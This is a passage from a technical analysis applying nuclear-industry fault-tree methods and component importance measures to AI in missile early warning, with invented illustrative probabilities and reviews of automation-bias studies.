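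The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, wrote the procedure for this judgement. NEI treats a component as a candidate for the significant group if it exceeds any one of three cut-offs:

| Measure | Cut-off | What exceeding it means |
|---|---|---|
| Fussell-Vesely importance, summed over all the component's basic events | 0.005 | Combinations involving the component contribute more than about 0.5% of the risk |
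| Highest risk achievement worth of any of the component's own basic events | 2 | The risk would more than double if that event were certain |
| Highest risk achievement worth of a common-cause event involving the component | 20 | The risk would rise more than twentyfold if the component and others like it failed together |

The risk is usually core damage frequency, the number of accidents expected to damage the reactor core each year. The procedure also covers the frequency of large, early releases of radioactive material. The third cut-off is higher because a common-cause event disables two or more sets of equipment at once.

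NEI illustrates the procedure with a valve. Its basic events include failing to open, failing to stay closed, being shut for maintenance, and failing together with one or two similar valves. None of these has a Fussell-Vesely importance above 0.004, but their sum is 0.011, which exceeds the first cut-off. The valve's highest individual risk achievement worth is 1.7, below the second cut-off, but the value for all three valves failing together is 54, well above the third.

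Importance values would have to be summed in the same way for an AI system, which might report a non-existent attack, fail to recognise a harmless rocket, or give no output when one is needed. Each failure would be a separate basic event, and if the AI were split into enough events, each could look minor. A sum can double-count, as with the 1.90 for S and A, but this error is fairly safe for screening because it overstates a component's importance.

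All five events in the launch example far exceed the first two cut-offs. The lowest Fussell-Vesely importance is 0.10, twenty times the cut-off, and the lowest risk achievement worth is 5. This is mostly because the example is so small. A power plant's model has so many basic events that a typical one contributes only a tiny fraction of the risk.

Making the AI more reliable would not get it below both cut-offs. Its Fussell-Vesely importance would fall below 0.005 only if it gave a false report in fewer than about one crisis in 220,000. By then its risk achievement worth would have risen to about 1,100, because the system's safety would depend almost entirely on the AI staying that reliable. Its risk achievement worth would fall below 2 only if it gave false reports in about half of all crises or more, so a regulator using that measure alone would class a very bad AI as less significant than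 a good one.

A component below all three cut-offs does not automatically get lighter treatment, because NEI also requires analysts to vary the model's assumptions and an expert panel to review the result. In July 2026, the NRC proposed an overhaul of reactor rules that would amend the 2004 rule, and it expected to finish the overhaul that December. However, NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) lists the 2004 rule only under changes for more highly enriched fuel.

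### Warnings about ranking by importance

The cut-offs have less theory behind them than their precision suggests. NEI based them on values that earlier applications had accepted. *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), a letter from the independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the NRC's chairman, called the definition of importance "somewhat arbitrary". The committee had seen other cut-offs in use, including a scheme that required a component to have both a Fussell-Vesely importance above 0.005 and a risk achievement worth above 2, unless the first was above 0.1 or the second above 100. It wrote that the relationship between such choices and the actual frequency of accidents was unknown.

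It also warned that an incomplete risk model distorts the measures. The launch example had this problem because it originally left out C, false data in the command centre's computers. A ranking without C would have put the radars first. With its invented probability of 0.00001 per crisis, C would have a Fussell-Vesely importance of only 0.009, but its risk achievement worth would be about 890, by far the highest in the tree.

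Events can also be lost when software discards unlikely cut sets to save time. If it dropped every set below one in a million, S-R-H-L would disappear from the example. The AI would then be in every remaining set, its Fussell-Vesely importance would be 1, and a perfect AI would seem to eliminate the risk. NEI recommends setting the cutoff at least 100,000 times below the total risk, which would keep all three sets.

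Deliberately pessimistic inputs cause a different distortion. NEI gives the example of a plant whose risk model exaggerates flooding. Flood scenarios then make up so much of the total risk that equipment unrelated to floods looks unimportant. NEI's remedy is to calculate the measures twice, with and without the dominant contributor. An analyst who gave the AI a high error rate to be cautious could make the radars look unimportant in the same way. When the cut set S-A-H-L is left out, the radars' Fussell-Vesely importance rises from 0.10 to 1, because both remaining cut sets contain R.

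The appendix to NRC's *RG 1.174*, in its 2011 revision, raises a similar concern about recovery actions, the steps operators take to stop an accident that has already started. If an analyst assumes that operators nearly always succeed in some scenario, the equipment in that scenario looks unimportant. The NRC suggests recalculating the rankings with all recovery actions removed. H is the failure of a recovery action, since it occurs when staff do not resolve an alarm in time. If an analyst assumed that staff were especially good at resolving alarms based on AI intelligence, the AI would fall in the Fussell-Vesely ranking even if it made as many errors as before. The lower rank would be only as reliable as the assumption about the staff.

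In the example as it stands, removing the staff check does not change the relative importance of the three sources. Removing the leader's decision as well would make a launch 50 times as likely, but the AI would still have a Fussell-Vesely importance of 0.99 and a risk achievement worth of 9.9. Both measures are ratios, and the human steps multiply the numerator and denominator by the same factor. Birnbaum importance is a difference between probabilities, so it would rise fiftyfold.

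For this reason, the NRC argues in its appendix that cut-offs should depend on a plant's total risk, not be the same everywhere. One per cent of a large risk can be worse than half of a small one. Ferrante (2025), in *RAI Responses on TR 3002025288*, describes an industry proposal that goes further for pipes and other parts that hold pressure. Its criteria would class such a part as less significant if it contributed less than one in a million a year to core damage frequency, whatever fraction of the total that was.

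## Failures that AI shares with other sensors and with human reviewers

The totals so far come from multiplying probabilities as if the failures were independent. In the worked example, a false AI report doesn't make a false satellite indication more likely, and staff resolve an alarm equally well whether or not an AI report supports it. The first assumption fails if one AI model reads both kinds of data, and the second fails if staff trust the AI.

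Zio (2025), in lecture slides on dependent failures, warns that analysts who ignore dependence can grossly underestimate risk, because dependent failures can defeat several protective barriers at once. He distinguishes two kinds. In a common-cause failure, one cause makes two or more components fail together, as in the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant, which human error started. In a cascading failure, one component's failure puts more load on the others and makes them more likely to fail. An AI error that corrupts two warning sources is a common-cause failure. A false AI report that makes staff worse at resolving an alarm is more like a cascading failure.

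### The beta-factor model

The simplest way to put a number on common causes is the beta-factor model, which dates from 1975. It assumes that a fixed fraction of a component's failures, called β, also strikes its partner, and that the rest are independent. If two identical components each fail with probability q, then:

Probability that both fail = βq + ((1 − β)q)²

Suppose two identical sensors each have a 1% chance of a false alarm, and β is 0.1 (both figures are invented). If their errors were independent, the probability that both are wrong would be 0.0001. With the shared cause, it is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.0011, which is eleven times as high. Adding a third identical sensor lowers the probability that all are wrong only to about 0.001, because the model assumes that the shared cause affects every sensor in the group.

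In practice, a common cause sometimes makes only some of the group fail. The alpha-factor model allows for this with separate fractions for failures that affect one component, two components and so on. O'Connor and Mosleh's *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment* describes it as one of the most widely adopted models, and the NRC supports it with a database of common-cause failures. There seems to be no such database for AI in missile warning, so any value of β there is a judgement.

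An analyst also has to decide which components belong in a group. Under NRC guidance, analysts look for similarities such as mission, manufacturer, maintenance and environment. For AI systems, the equivalents would include a shared base model, training data, supplier or software update. According to the guidance, uncertainty about these groups can lead analysts to overestimate common-cause failure. Two systems therefore do not belong in the same group merely because both use AI.

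### One AI model behind two warning sources

Suppose that one AI model processes both the satellite data and the intelligence, and that a shared error, M, makes both falsely indicate an attack. M has an invented probability of 0.001 per crisis. The analyst adds it to the tree in two places:

```
False satellite indication
└─ OR
   ├─ S: error in the satellite source alone     0.01
   └─ M: shared AI error                         0.001

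False intelligence of an imminent attack
└─ OR
   ├─ A: error in the intelligence alone         0.1
   └─ M: shared AI error                         0.001
```

M satisfies the two-out-of-three vote by itself, so the tree gains a three-event minimal cut set, M-H-L. Its probability is 0.001 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.00002, which raises the total from 0.000022 to 0.000042. M is a tenth as likely as S and a hundredth as likely as A, but it nearly doubles the risk because it is as likely as S and A occurring together by chance (0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001).

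M's risk achievement worth is about 475, compared with 98 for the radars, the highest value of any single event in the original tree. Adding M lowers the satellites' value from 91 to 48 and the AI's from 9.9 to 5.7, because the same increase in risk is now measured against a larger total. An analyst who listed S and A without M would miss the event that most needs guarding against, which could be a faulty update to the shared model.

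The calculation above adds M to the existing error rates. An analyst could instead keep each source's total error rate the same and vary how many of the errors are shared:

| Share of false satellite indications that come from the shared error | Launch probability per crisis (invented inputs) | Multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000022 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.000024 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 0.000040 | 1.8 |
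| 50% | 0.00011 | 5 |
| All | 0.00020 | 9 |

Each source's error rate is the same in every row of this table. Testing the sources separately would therefore give the same results in every row, even though the risk in the last row is nine times that in the first.

Older, rule-based AI can also share failures with other sensors and human reviewers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), a report on an expert workshop, states that the United States already uses such AI to fuse data from several command centres for early warning.

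### Staff who believe the AI

In the second case, the warning sources are independent again, but an AI report of an imminent attack raises the probability that the staff fail to resolve the alarm from 0.2 to 0.6 (both figures are invented).

| Minimal cut set | Calculation (invented inputs) | Probability per crisis |
|---|---|---|
| S-A-H-L | 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.1 | 0.00006 |
| R-A-H-L | 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.1 | 0.000006 |
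| S-R-H-L | 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.2 × 0.1 | 0.0000002 |
| Sum | | 0.000066 |

The total triples because nearly all of it came from cut sets that include a false AI report. The AI's Birnbaum importance also triples, from 0.00022 to 0.00066, but its risk achievement worth, which is a ratio, stays at about 10.

The staff check becomes much less valuable. Removing it here would make a launch only 1.7 times as likely, compared with five times in the original example, because the check already fails in most of the cases where it is needed to prevent a launch.

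The two kinds of dependence compound. If one model served both sources and staff also trusted its reports, the launch probability would be about 0.00013, nearly six times the original. If the leader also trusted the AI in the second case, and the chance of a launch order after a false AI report rose from 0.1 to 0.3, the launch probability would be about 0.0002, nine times the original.

In a tree this small, an analyst can handle the dependence by first asking whether A occurs and then using the matching value of H. Large trees need more elaborate methods. *Calculation of the System Unavailability Measures of Component Importance* (Andrews and Lunt, 2024) uses a method called Dynamic and Dependent Tree Theory. It splits the tree into independent modules, so that only the events that depend on each other need more complicated models, and then combines the results with binary decision diagrams.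 In one of the paper's examples, two pumps share a load, so when one fails, the other becomes more likely to fail.

Andrews and Lunt show how to calculate Birnbaum importance, criticality importance, risk achievement worth and risk reduction worth for such trees. They work from each measure's definition, comparing the system with a component failed and with it working, and let the probabilities of events that depend on the component change too. For the AI, this means setting the probability of H to 0.6 when A is true and 0.2 when A is false. They leave out Fussell-Vesely importance because it requires the minimal cut sets, which their method does not calculate.

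### Evidence that people follow wrong AI advice

In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) warned that automation bias could lead people to surrender their judgement to a nuclear warning system in a crisis. The closest experiment to this situation comes from Tao's undergraduate thesis, which Tao summarises in *AI-nuclear integration*. Tao showed 113 people five imagined crises between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 warning indicators and a time limit of one minute and 45 seconds. In the last crisis, the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the AI put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67% and recommended striking first.

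Of the participants whose AI had been reliable until then, 31.4% launched a nuclear attack, compared with 8.8% of those without an AI. The ratio of 3.6 is close to the invented tripling of H, but the two are different quantities because Tao measured decisions to strike first, which combine the staff's judgement with the leader's. Most participants had no relevant expertise, and no group received the same advice from a human, so participants might have trusted any adviser with a good record.

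Other experiments suggest that the problem also occurs outside imagined nuclear crises. UC Merced's *Study* (2024) describes simulated life-or-death decisions in which about two thirds of people changed their minds when a robot disagreed with them, although its advice was random and the researchers had told them it could be wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help. They were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when they had a more favourable view of AI or when correcting them took extra effort, and resolving a missile alarm takes a lot of effort in very little time.

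Military personnel may be less likely than the public to follow wrong advice from an AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, which the researchers said came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier trials with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the AI was wrong, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%.

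Cadets also changed their answers about as often for a human analyst as for an AI, but nearly twice as often when they believed the source had been through extensive testing. This is sensible if the testing was good, but it also means that the better an AI's reputation, the less likely staff are to question one of its rare errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

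Improving the AI could therefore achieve less than expected. Suppose a better model halved A from 0.1 to 0.05, but staff trusted it more, so H doubled from 0.2 to 0.4 whenever it reported an attack (all figures are invented). The launch probability would still be 0.000022. Staff who stopped practising without the AI might also lose skill, as participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop feared. H would then rise even for alarms that involved no AI report.

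An organisation's practices can add to the problem. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which US Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people. Errors in the automated identification of aircraft contributed, as did an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. The paper's own experiment, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, found that people who knew least about AI were slightly averse to it, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and those who knew most came closer to an appropriate level of trust.

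### Evidence that people distrust and override machines

Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, means rejecting a machine's advice even when there is good reason to follow it. The largest military experiment found algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Shereshevsky ran the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. It appeared in July as *Black Box Warfare* (2026), and he describes it in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). According to the abstract, which Schneier reposted in *AI for Military Support* (2026), they tested a close replica of a real AI targeting aid on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI, especially if many civilians were at risk. More detailed information removed the difference.

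This is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically approve whatever an AI recommends, but weaker evidence that they catch its errors, because the study compared their willingness to approve strikes. People can be wary of AI in general and still miss a particular mistake. Shereshevsky himself cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

Reports from the war in Gaza conflict on how much human review AI targeting received. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) repeats an account by *+972 Magazine* that Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI targeting system. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong.

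Kahn and colleagues also report high algorithm aversion, with both cadets and the public rejecting correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This figure probably overstates distrust, because they counted people as following the advice only if they switched their answer, so someone who already agreed with the AI could count as rejecting it. They report 516 cadet trials, close to the 524 expected if they included every easier round with AI advice, whether or not the AI disagreed with the cadet.

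In a launch tree, distrust of AI can lower or raise the risk. If suspicion of AI warnings reduced H to 0.1 (an invented figure) whenever an AI reported an attack, the launch probability would halve. But staff might also reject an AI's correct explanation that a signal was harmless. Kahn and colleagues cite the US warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output.

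Training seems to help with over-reliance. In Tao's experiment, a third group saw the AI make an obvious, serious mistake in one of the four earlier crises. In the last crisis, 9.1% of this group launched, almost the same as in the group without AI. One bad experience was enough to undo the over-reliance, at least within a short survey. West Point's training may explain its cadets' lower error rate, but Kahn and colleagues could not establish this. The cadets volunteered for the survey, knew more about AI and took part three years after the public sample. They also did much better in the practice rounds, although a regression that controlled for practice scores and AI knowledge still found a difference.

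### Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

A military could try to avoid shared errors by having a second AI model check the first. That works only if the second model is usually right when the first is wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%.

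Using different suppliers reduced the overlap only slightly. On the second set, sharing a developer raised agreement by about seven percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about eight. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different developers. Kim and colleagues also had models grade one another's answers. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves because they marked wrong answers as correct when they had made the same mistake.

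Newer models still tend to make the same errors as one another. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a benchmark from October, found that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote often failed to pick it.

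For missile warning, the relevant measure is how often a second model is wrong when the first one is. Agreement on wrong answers is less suitable because two models that are both wrong always agree if the only possible answers are "attack" and "no attack". *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) comes closer to the relevant measure. Spiro gave models from three companies 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 would mean no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. All three models also tended to overestimate the chance that an event would happen, which is the more dangerous direction when the event is an attack.

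To see what such a correlation would mean for a second AI check, suppose that two models are each wrong 10% of the time (an invented figure). If r is the correlation between their errors, then:

Probability that the second is wrong when the first is = 0.1 + 0.9r

| Correlation | Second model also wrong | First model's errors that the second could catch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 90% |
| 0.2, within the range for human forecasters | 28% | 72% |
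| 0.77, as for the three AI models | 79% | 21% |

The last row is probably too pessimistic. Spiro measured errors as the gap between a forecast and what happened, so when something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. Some of the correlation he found reflects such surprises rather than shared flaws in the models. The models were also older, and none of these studies tested software that reads infrared or radar data. The studies still give good reason not to assume that two AI models err independently.

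AI errors might overlap with human ones even when staff never see the AI's output. Spiro found that human forecasters' biases before ChatGPT's release resembled those of AI models across five subject areas, and he suggests the models learned these biases from human writing. Five subject areas are too few to settle the question, and the resemblance disappeared in later forecasts. He found no detectable influence of AI on human forecasts after the release, but his test could easily have missed a small effect.

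A check that uses different data or a different method should be more independent than another language model. Satellites and radars already provide such a check for missile detection. Tao recommends training AI systems differently and running them in parallel, so that one model's output never becomes another's input. In a separate part of the thesis, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 took the participants' place. Neither launched in the final crisis without AI advice, but with it GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four. Both models are old and the samples are tiny, but the result shows how an AI reviewer could repeat the error it was supposed to catch.

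### What a human in the loop is worth

The value of a human check depends on how often the reviewer fails when the AI is wrong. The reviewer's average performance is a poor guide to this, because someone who handles ordinary alarms well may still accept a false alarm when an AI report supports it.

| Staff's position when the AI falsely reports an attack | H (invented) | Increase in launch risk if the check were removed |
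|---|---|---|
| Suspicious of the AI, with their own data and enough time | 0.1 | 10 times |
| Unaffected by the AI | 0.2 | 5 times |
| Inclined to believe the AI | 0.6 | 1.7 times |
| Able to see only the AI's conclusion | 1 | None |

In the last row, the human is still in the loop but no longer acts as a barrier. The analyst should set H to true whenever A occurs, which shortens S-A-H-L to S-A-L. The same applies if the decision time runs out before staff can check anything, or if procedures require them to accept the AI's assessment. Kahn and colleagues point out that such procedures could cause errors even if no individual operator had automation bias.

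Reviewers who all depend on the same AI report should not count as several independent barriers. If a duty officer, a commander and a president's adviser each read the same AI summary, multiplying their separate failure rates would give far too low an estimate of the chance that all three fail. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that AI makes it easier for analysts to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of where the data came from. Later reviewers would also have trouble seeing where it came from.

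A human check should be a separate event in the tree when the reviewer has separate evidence, time to examine it and the authority to reject the AI's conclusion. NORAD's staff had separate evidence in 1980, when direct sensor feeds exposed the faulty chip's errors, and so did the officials who went back to the intelligence about the Chinese ship. Even a check that meets these conditions is only partly independent, and its failure rate should come from exercises in which the AI is wrong and the staff have not been warned.

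## How adding AI changes the rest of the tree

An importance measure changes the probability of one basic event and holds the others fixed. Installing an AI system would probably change several at once. In the worked example, software that sometimes produces a false intelligence report (A) might also help staff explain alarms, which would lower H, the chance that an alarm stays unresolved. A basic event such as "the AI fails" also leaves out how AI affects the risk when it works properly. Saltini and colleagues point out that warning, decision support and targeting are so closely linked that AI could change several of them together.

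### The case that AI makes warning safer

Saltini and colleagues expect AI to reduce false alarms by combining data from different sensors, and to confirm real threats sooner. In *Out of the Loop* (2025), Schwartz and Horowitz summarise the optimists' argument that more accurate and timely warning would give leaders longer to consider a response. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation estimates that a US president might have less than 20 minutes to decide, and thinks AI could make close calls less likely. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) concludes that AI could greatly reduce the risk of inadvertent escalation if it can give leaders more time to decide.

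Staff also have more to review than they used to. Hayes writes that hundreds of missiles may fly in a day of a war such as the one between the United States and Iran, compared with 6 to 20 in an uneventful shift at the US base that runs the warning satellites. Software that quickly sorted the obvious cases would leave people more time for the ambiguous ones.

Experience in other industries gives this argument some support. Horowitz and colleagues note that automation has made nuclear power plants and airliners safer, though rule-based systems often perform poorly in situations their designers did not foresee. Designers can foresee the need to match a signal to a planned launch, and the STRATCOM instruction that Hayes analyses already sorts planned domestic and cooperative launches, including research rockets, by how likely sensors are to detect them. It is much harder to prepare a system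 to recognise an unfamiliar reflection of sunlight, as in 1983.

These benefits are mostly forecasts. The closest thing to an observed benefit comes from NORAD's Pathfinder system. Mishra and Reiner write that it has let operators assess threats faster, but they do not say how much faster.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a February 2026 meeting where experts thought that using AI to merge early-warning data might increase the risk of accidental error, but that using it to analyse intelligence could improve the analysis. One panelist argued that slowness can be useful, because diplomacy and other human contacts give a crisis time to cool. The European Leadership Network's *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (2025) describes many of the risks and benefits as heavily interconnected.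 A fault tree can include both the risks and the benefits in one calculation.

### How long an alarm stays unresolved

Barrett and colleagues use a simple formula for whether staff explain an alarm in time. If w is the decision time and y is the average time staff take to resolve an alarm, then:

Probability that the alarm is still unresolved when time runs out = exp(−w/y)

This assumes that staff are equally likely to find the explanation in each minute, however long they have already been looking.

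Suppose leaders have 8 minutes (w) and staff take 5 minutes on average (y); both figures are invented. The formula gives exp(−1.6), or 0.20, the value of H in the worked example. If AI halved the average to 2.5 minutes, H would fall to exp(−3.2), or 0.04. Halving y always squares the probability, and doubling w has the same effect because H depends only on the ratio w/y.

The benefit depends heavily on the type of attack the alarm suggests. The next table uses Barrett and colleagues' most likely values for decision time under launch on warning and for resolution time (3.5 minutes). The halved resolution time is invented.

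| Apparent attack | Decision time, minutes | Unresolved at 3.5 minutes on average | Unresolved at 1.75 minutes on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine missiles at Russia | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Submarine missiles at the United States | 3.25 | 40% | 16% |
| Land-based missiles at Russia | 16 | 1% | 0.01% |
| Land-based missiles at the United States | 20.25 | 0.3% | 0.001% |

Faster software does not help when an alarm leaves no time, whereas moving submarines away does. For land-based missiles, the software greatly reduces a probability that is already small. Its largest absolute benefit is in the second row, where time is short but not zero.

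Using an average decision time can therefore exaggerate what AI would achieve. If half of all alarms leave no time and the other half leave 16 minutes, the average is still 8 minutes, but cutting the resolution time from 5 minutes to 2.5 would lower H only from 0.52 to 0.50.

An average resolution time can mislead in the same way, because AI may speed up only the easy cases. Suppose three quarters of alarms take 4 minutes on average and the rest take 8, so the overall average is 5 and H is 0.19 with 8 minutes available. If AI cut the easy alarms to 40 seconds and did nothing for the hard ones, the overall average would fall to 2.5 minutes. H would then be 0.09, more than twice the 0.04 that the formula gives for that average. (These figures are also invented.)

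A military might also use the time AI saves to act sooner. If resolution time fell from 5 minutes to 2.5 but planners shortened the decision time from 8 minutes to 4, H would still be 0.20. Horowitz and colleagues think a state worried about losing its nuclear forces in a first strike would be more likely to automate early warning to respond faster. Such a state might gain little safety from AI.

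### The same tree with and without AI

Suppose that without AI, human analysts falsely report an imminent attack in 2% of crises and staff fail to resolve 20% of alarms. With AI, the false-report rate rises to 10%, but the share of alarms that staff fail to resolve falls to 4%. The other three probabilities are the same as in the worked example. All the probabilities are invented.

| | Without AI | With AI |
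|---|---|---|
| A: false intelligence of an attack | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| H: staff do not resolve the alarm | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Launch probability per crisis | 4.6 in a million | 4.4 in a million |
| Fussell-Vesely importance of A | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Birnbaum importance of A | 0.00022 | 0.000044 |
| Risk achievement worth of A | 48 | 9.9 |
| Risk reduction worth of A | 23 | 111 |

The two systems are almost equally dangerous, with AI lowering the total risk by about 3%. Fussell-Vesely importance is above 0.95 in both, even though one contains no AI, so a high value does not show whether AI has raised or lowered the risk. The other measures change about fivefold and seem to conflict, because the fall in risk achievement worth could look like an improvement and the rise in risk reduction worth like a deterioration. Analysts can determine AI's effect on the risk only by comparing the two totals.

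Risk reduction worth is especially easy to misread. Removing the AI would raise the risk by about 4%, rather than make it 111 times smaller, because human analysts would still make mistakes and staff would go back to resolving alarms more slowly.

Adding up the effects of separate changes also gives the wrong answer. An analyst could multiply each event's Birnbaum importance in the system without AI by the change in its probability, then add the results. This predicts that AI would add 14 launches per million crises, but it removes 0.16. The prediction is wrong because each Birnbaum value is calculated with the other event's probability unchanged, and extra false reports do much less harm once staff resolve most alarms.

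Separating the two uses of AI is more informative:

| Use of AI (invented inputs) | A | H | Launches per million crises |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.2 | 4.6 |
| Intelligence reports only | 0.1 | 0.2 | 22 |
| Resolving alarms only | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.9 |
| Both | 0.1 | 0.04 | 4.4 |
| Both, and half as many false satellite indications | 0.1 | 0.04 | 2.4 |

Using AI for both tasks carries about the same risk as using none, because the large harm from AI in the intelligence reports nearly cancels the large benefit from using it to resolve alarms. With these numbers, the safest choice is to use AI to resolve alarms but keep it out of the intelligence reports. The Federation of American Scientists lists a similar policy option, which is to favour lower-risk uses of AI and stop them from spreading into more sensitive decisions. The close links that Saltini and colleagues describe could make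 this separation hard to maintain.

The small advantage of using AI for both jobs is also fragile. If the average resolution time were six seconds longer, at 2.6 minutes instead of 2.5, the total would be 5.1 in a million and AI would have made things worse.

A more serious doubt is whether AI would help staff resolve an alarm supported by the AI's own false report. If H stayed at 0.2 whenever the AI report was false, the total would be about 22 in a million, and over-reliance on the AI could raise it further. Alarms that involve an AI error account for nearly all the risk, so the comparison needs a value of H for those alarms.

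### False alarms against missed attacks

A system can also produce fewer false alarms simply because it requires more evidence before raising one. The STRATCOM instruction describes an adjustable relationship between a warning system's performance and the number of anomalous reports it makes, and states that the potential for such reports "can never be eliminated".

For example, suppose that software gives every event a score for how much it resembles an attack. Harmless events score 0 on average and real attacks score 4, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. The software raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. (The scores are invented and follow a normal distribution.)

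| Software | Threshold | Harmless events that cause an alarm | Real attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Original, with a stricter threshold | 3 | 0.13% | 16% |
| Better at telling them apart (attacks average 5) | 3 | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The last two rows have the same false-alarm rate, 94% below the original. The software has improved in one case, but in the other someone has only changed a setting, and the system misses seven times as many attacks. A supplier's claim to have cut false alarms by 94% would fit either case, so a buyer needs to see both error rates.

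Missed attacks lie outside the launch tree and need one of their own:

```
Leaders get no high-confidence warning of a real attack   (top event)
└─ OR
   ├─ Too few sources report the attack
   │  └─ VOTE: at least 2 of 3 miss it
   │     ├─ Satellites                                    0.01
   │     ├─ Radars                                        0.01
   │     └─ Intelligence                                  0.5
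   └─ Staff wrongly explain the alarm away                0.02
```

These probabilities are invented and apply only if an attack is under way. The staff check has moved from an AND gate to an OR gate. In the launch tree, staff who dismiss an alarm prevent a disaster, but here wrongly dismissing one is enough to cause the top event. The total probability of the top event is 3.0%. If AI made staff quicker to accept harmless explanations, and their chance of wrongly dismissing a real alarm rose from 2% to 5%, the total would double to 6.0%.

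Comparing the two trees requires an estimate of how likely a real attack is. If 1 in 1,000 crises involved a real attack, an invented figure, the doubling would add about 30 missed attacks per million crises. Using AI only to resolve alarms prevented 3.7 mistaken launches per million crises. The change would be worthwhile only to someone who considers a mistaken launch at least eight times as bad as a missed attack.

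There are reasons to think a mistaken launch is that much worse than a missed attack. It starts a nuclear war that might never have happened, while a state that misses an attack may still be able to retaliate with its surviving submarines. But an adversary who learned that a warning system often missed attacks might be more willing to try one.

Militaries sometimes weigh the two errors unequally. Under the STRATCOM instruction, an operator in the regional warning system who fails to release a valid missile report has caused a "mission failure". A false report has its own category, and the operator must send a cancellation. Horowitz and colleagues cite the political scientist Scott Sagan, who thinks it is effectively impossible for a nuclear force to both always be ready to launch and never launch by mistake.

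### When silence counts as an attack

Software that stays silent when it is unsure can cause alarm, even though silence may seem cautious. Barrett and colleagues quote Blair's explanation that NORAD treated a lost sensor as a sign of attack during crises because it feared sabotage or jamming. They also cite an account of Russian doctrine in which an attack on key parts of the warning or command system during a crisis could lead Russia to consider a first strike.

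In this example, a crisis has already made strategic warning positive, so one more sign of attack is enough. The software that reads the satellite data gives a false indication in 1% of crises and goes silent in 2%. A more cautious version would halve the false indications but go silent twice as often. The probabilities for the radars, staff and leader are the original ones, and all the inputs are invented.

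| Satellite software | Launch probability if commanders ignore outages | Launch probability if they treat outages as signs of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00022 | 0.00062 |
| More cautious | 0.00012 | 0.00092 |

The cautious version cuts the risk by almost half if commanders ignore outages, but raises it by half if they do not. Engineers who tested the software in calm conditions would see only the reduction in risk.

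Explaining the silence should help, because NORAD feared outages that nobody could explain. The STRATCOM instruction already requires regional warning units to report any loss of capability lasting more than two minutes, its cause, and the expected recovery time. AI software could similarly display a message that it was withholding an assessment because the data were poor, although staff would have to trust that message during a possible cyberattack.

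### When a working component contributes to the failure

A silent system can also make a launch less likely, because it cannot report a missile that is not there. Ordinary fault trees do not allow for this because they are coherent, which means that every component matters and an extra failure can never improve the state of the system. In a non-coherent tree, the absence of a basic event can contribute to the top event. This is represented by a NOT gate, whose output is true when its input is false.

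Andrews and Beeson (2003), in *Birnbaum's Measure of Component Importance for Noncoherent Systems*, note that many analysts discourage NOT gates because the gates complicate the calculation and because a design in which working parts help cause a failure looks bad. But Andrews and Beeson consider NOT gates essential for systems that do several jobs. Their example is a gas detector that should warn the operator, shut down the process and cut the power. In one case they examine, the operator gets the warning but the other two actions fail, which requires two relays to have failed while a sensor, the control unit and the alarm all work.

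The 2013 launch tree is non-coherent too. In its full version, a NOT gate connects the crisis condition to the calm branch, because a launch in calm times requires that there be no crisis. There is no crisis about 99.9% of the time, so leaving out the gate would change the calm branch by only about 0.1%.

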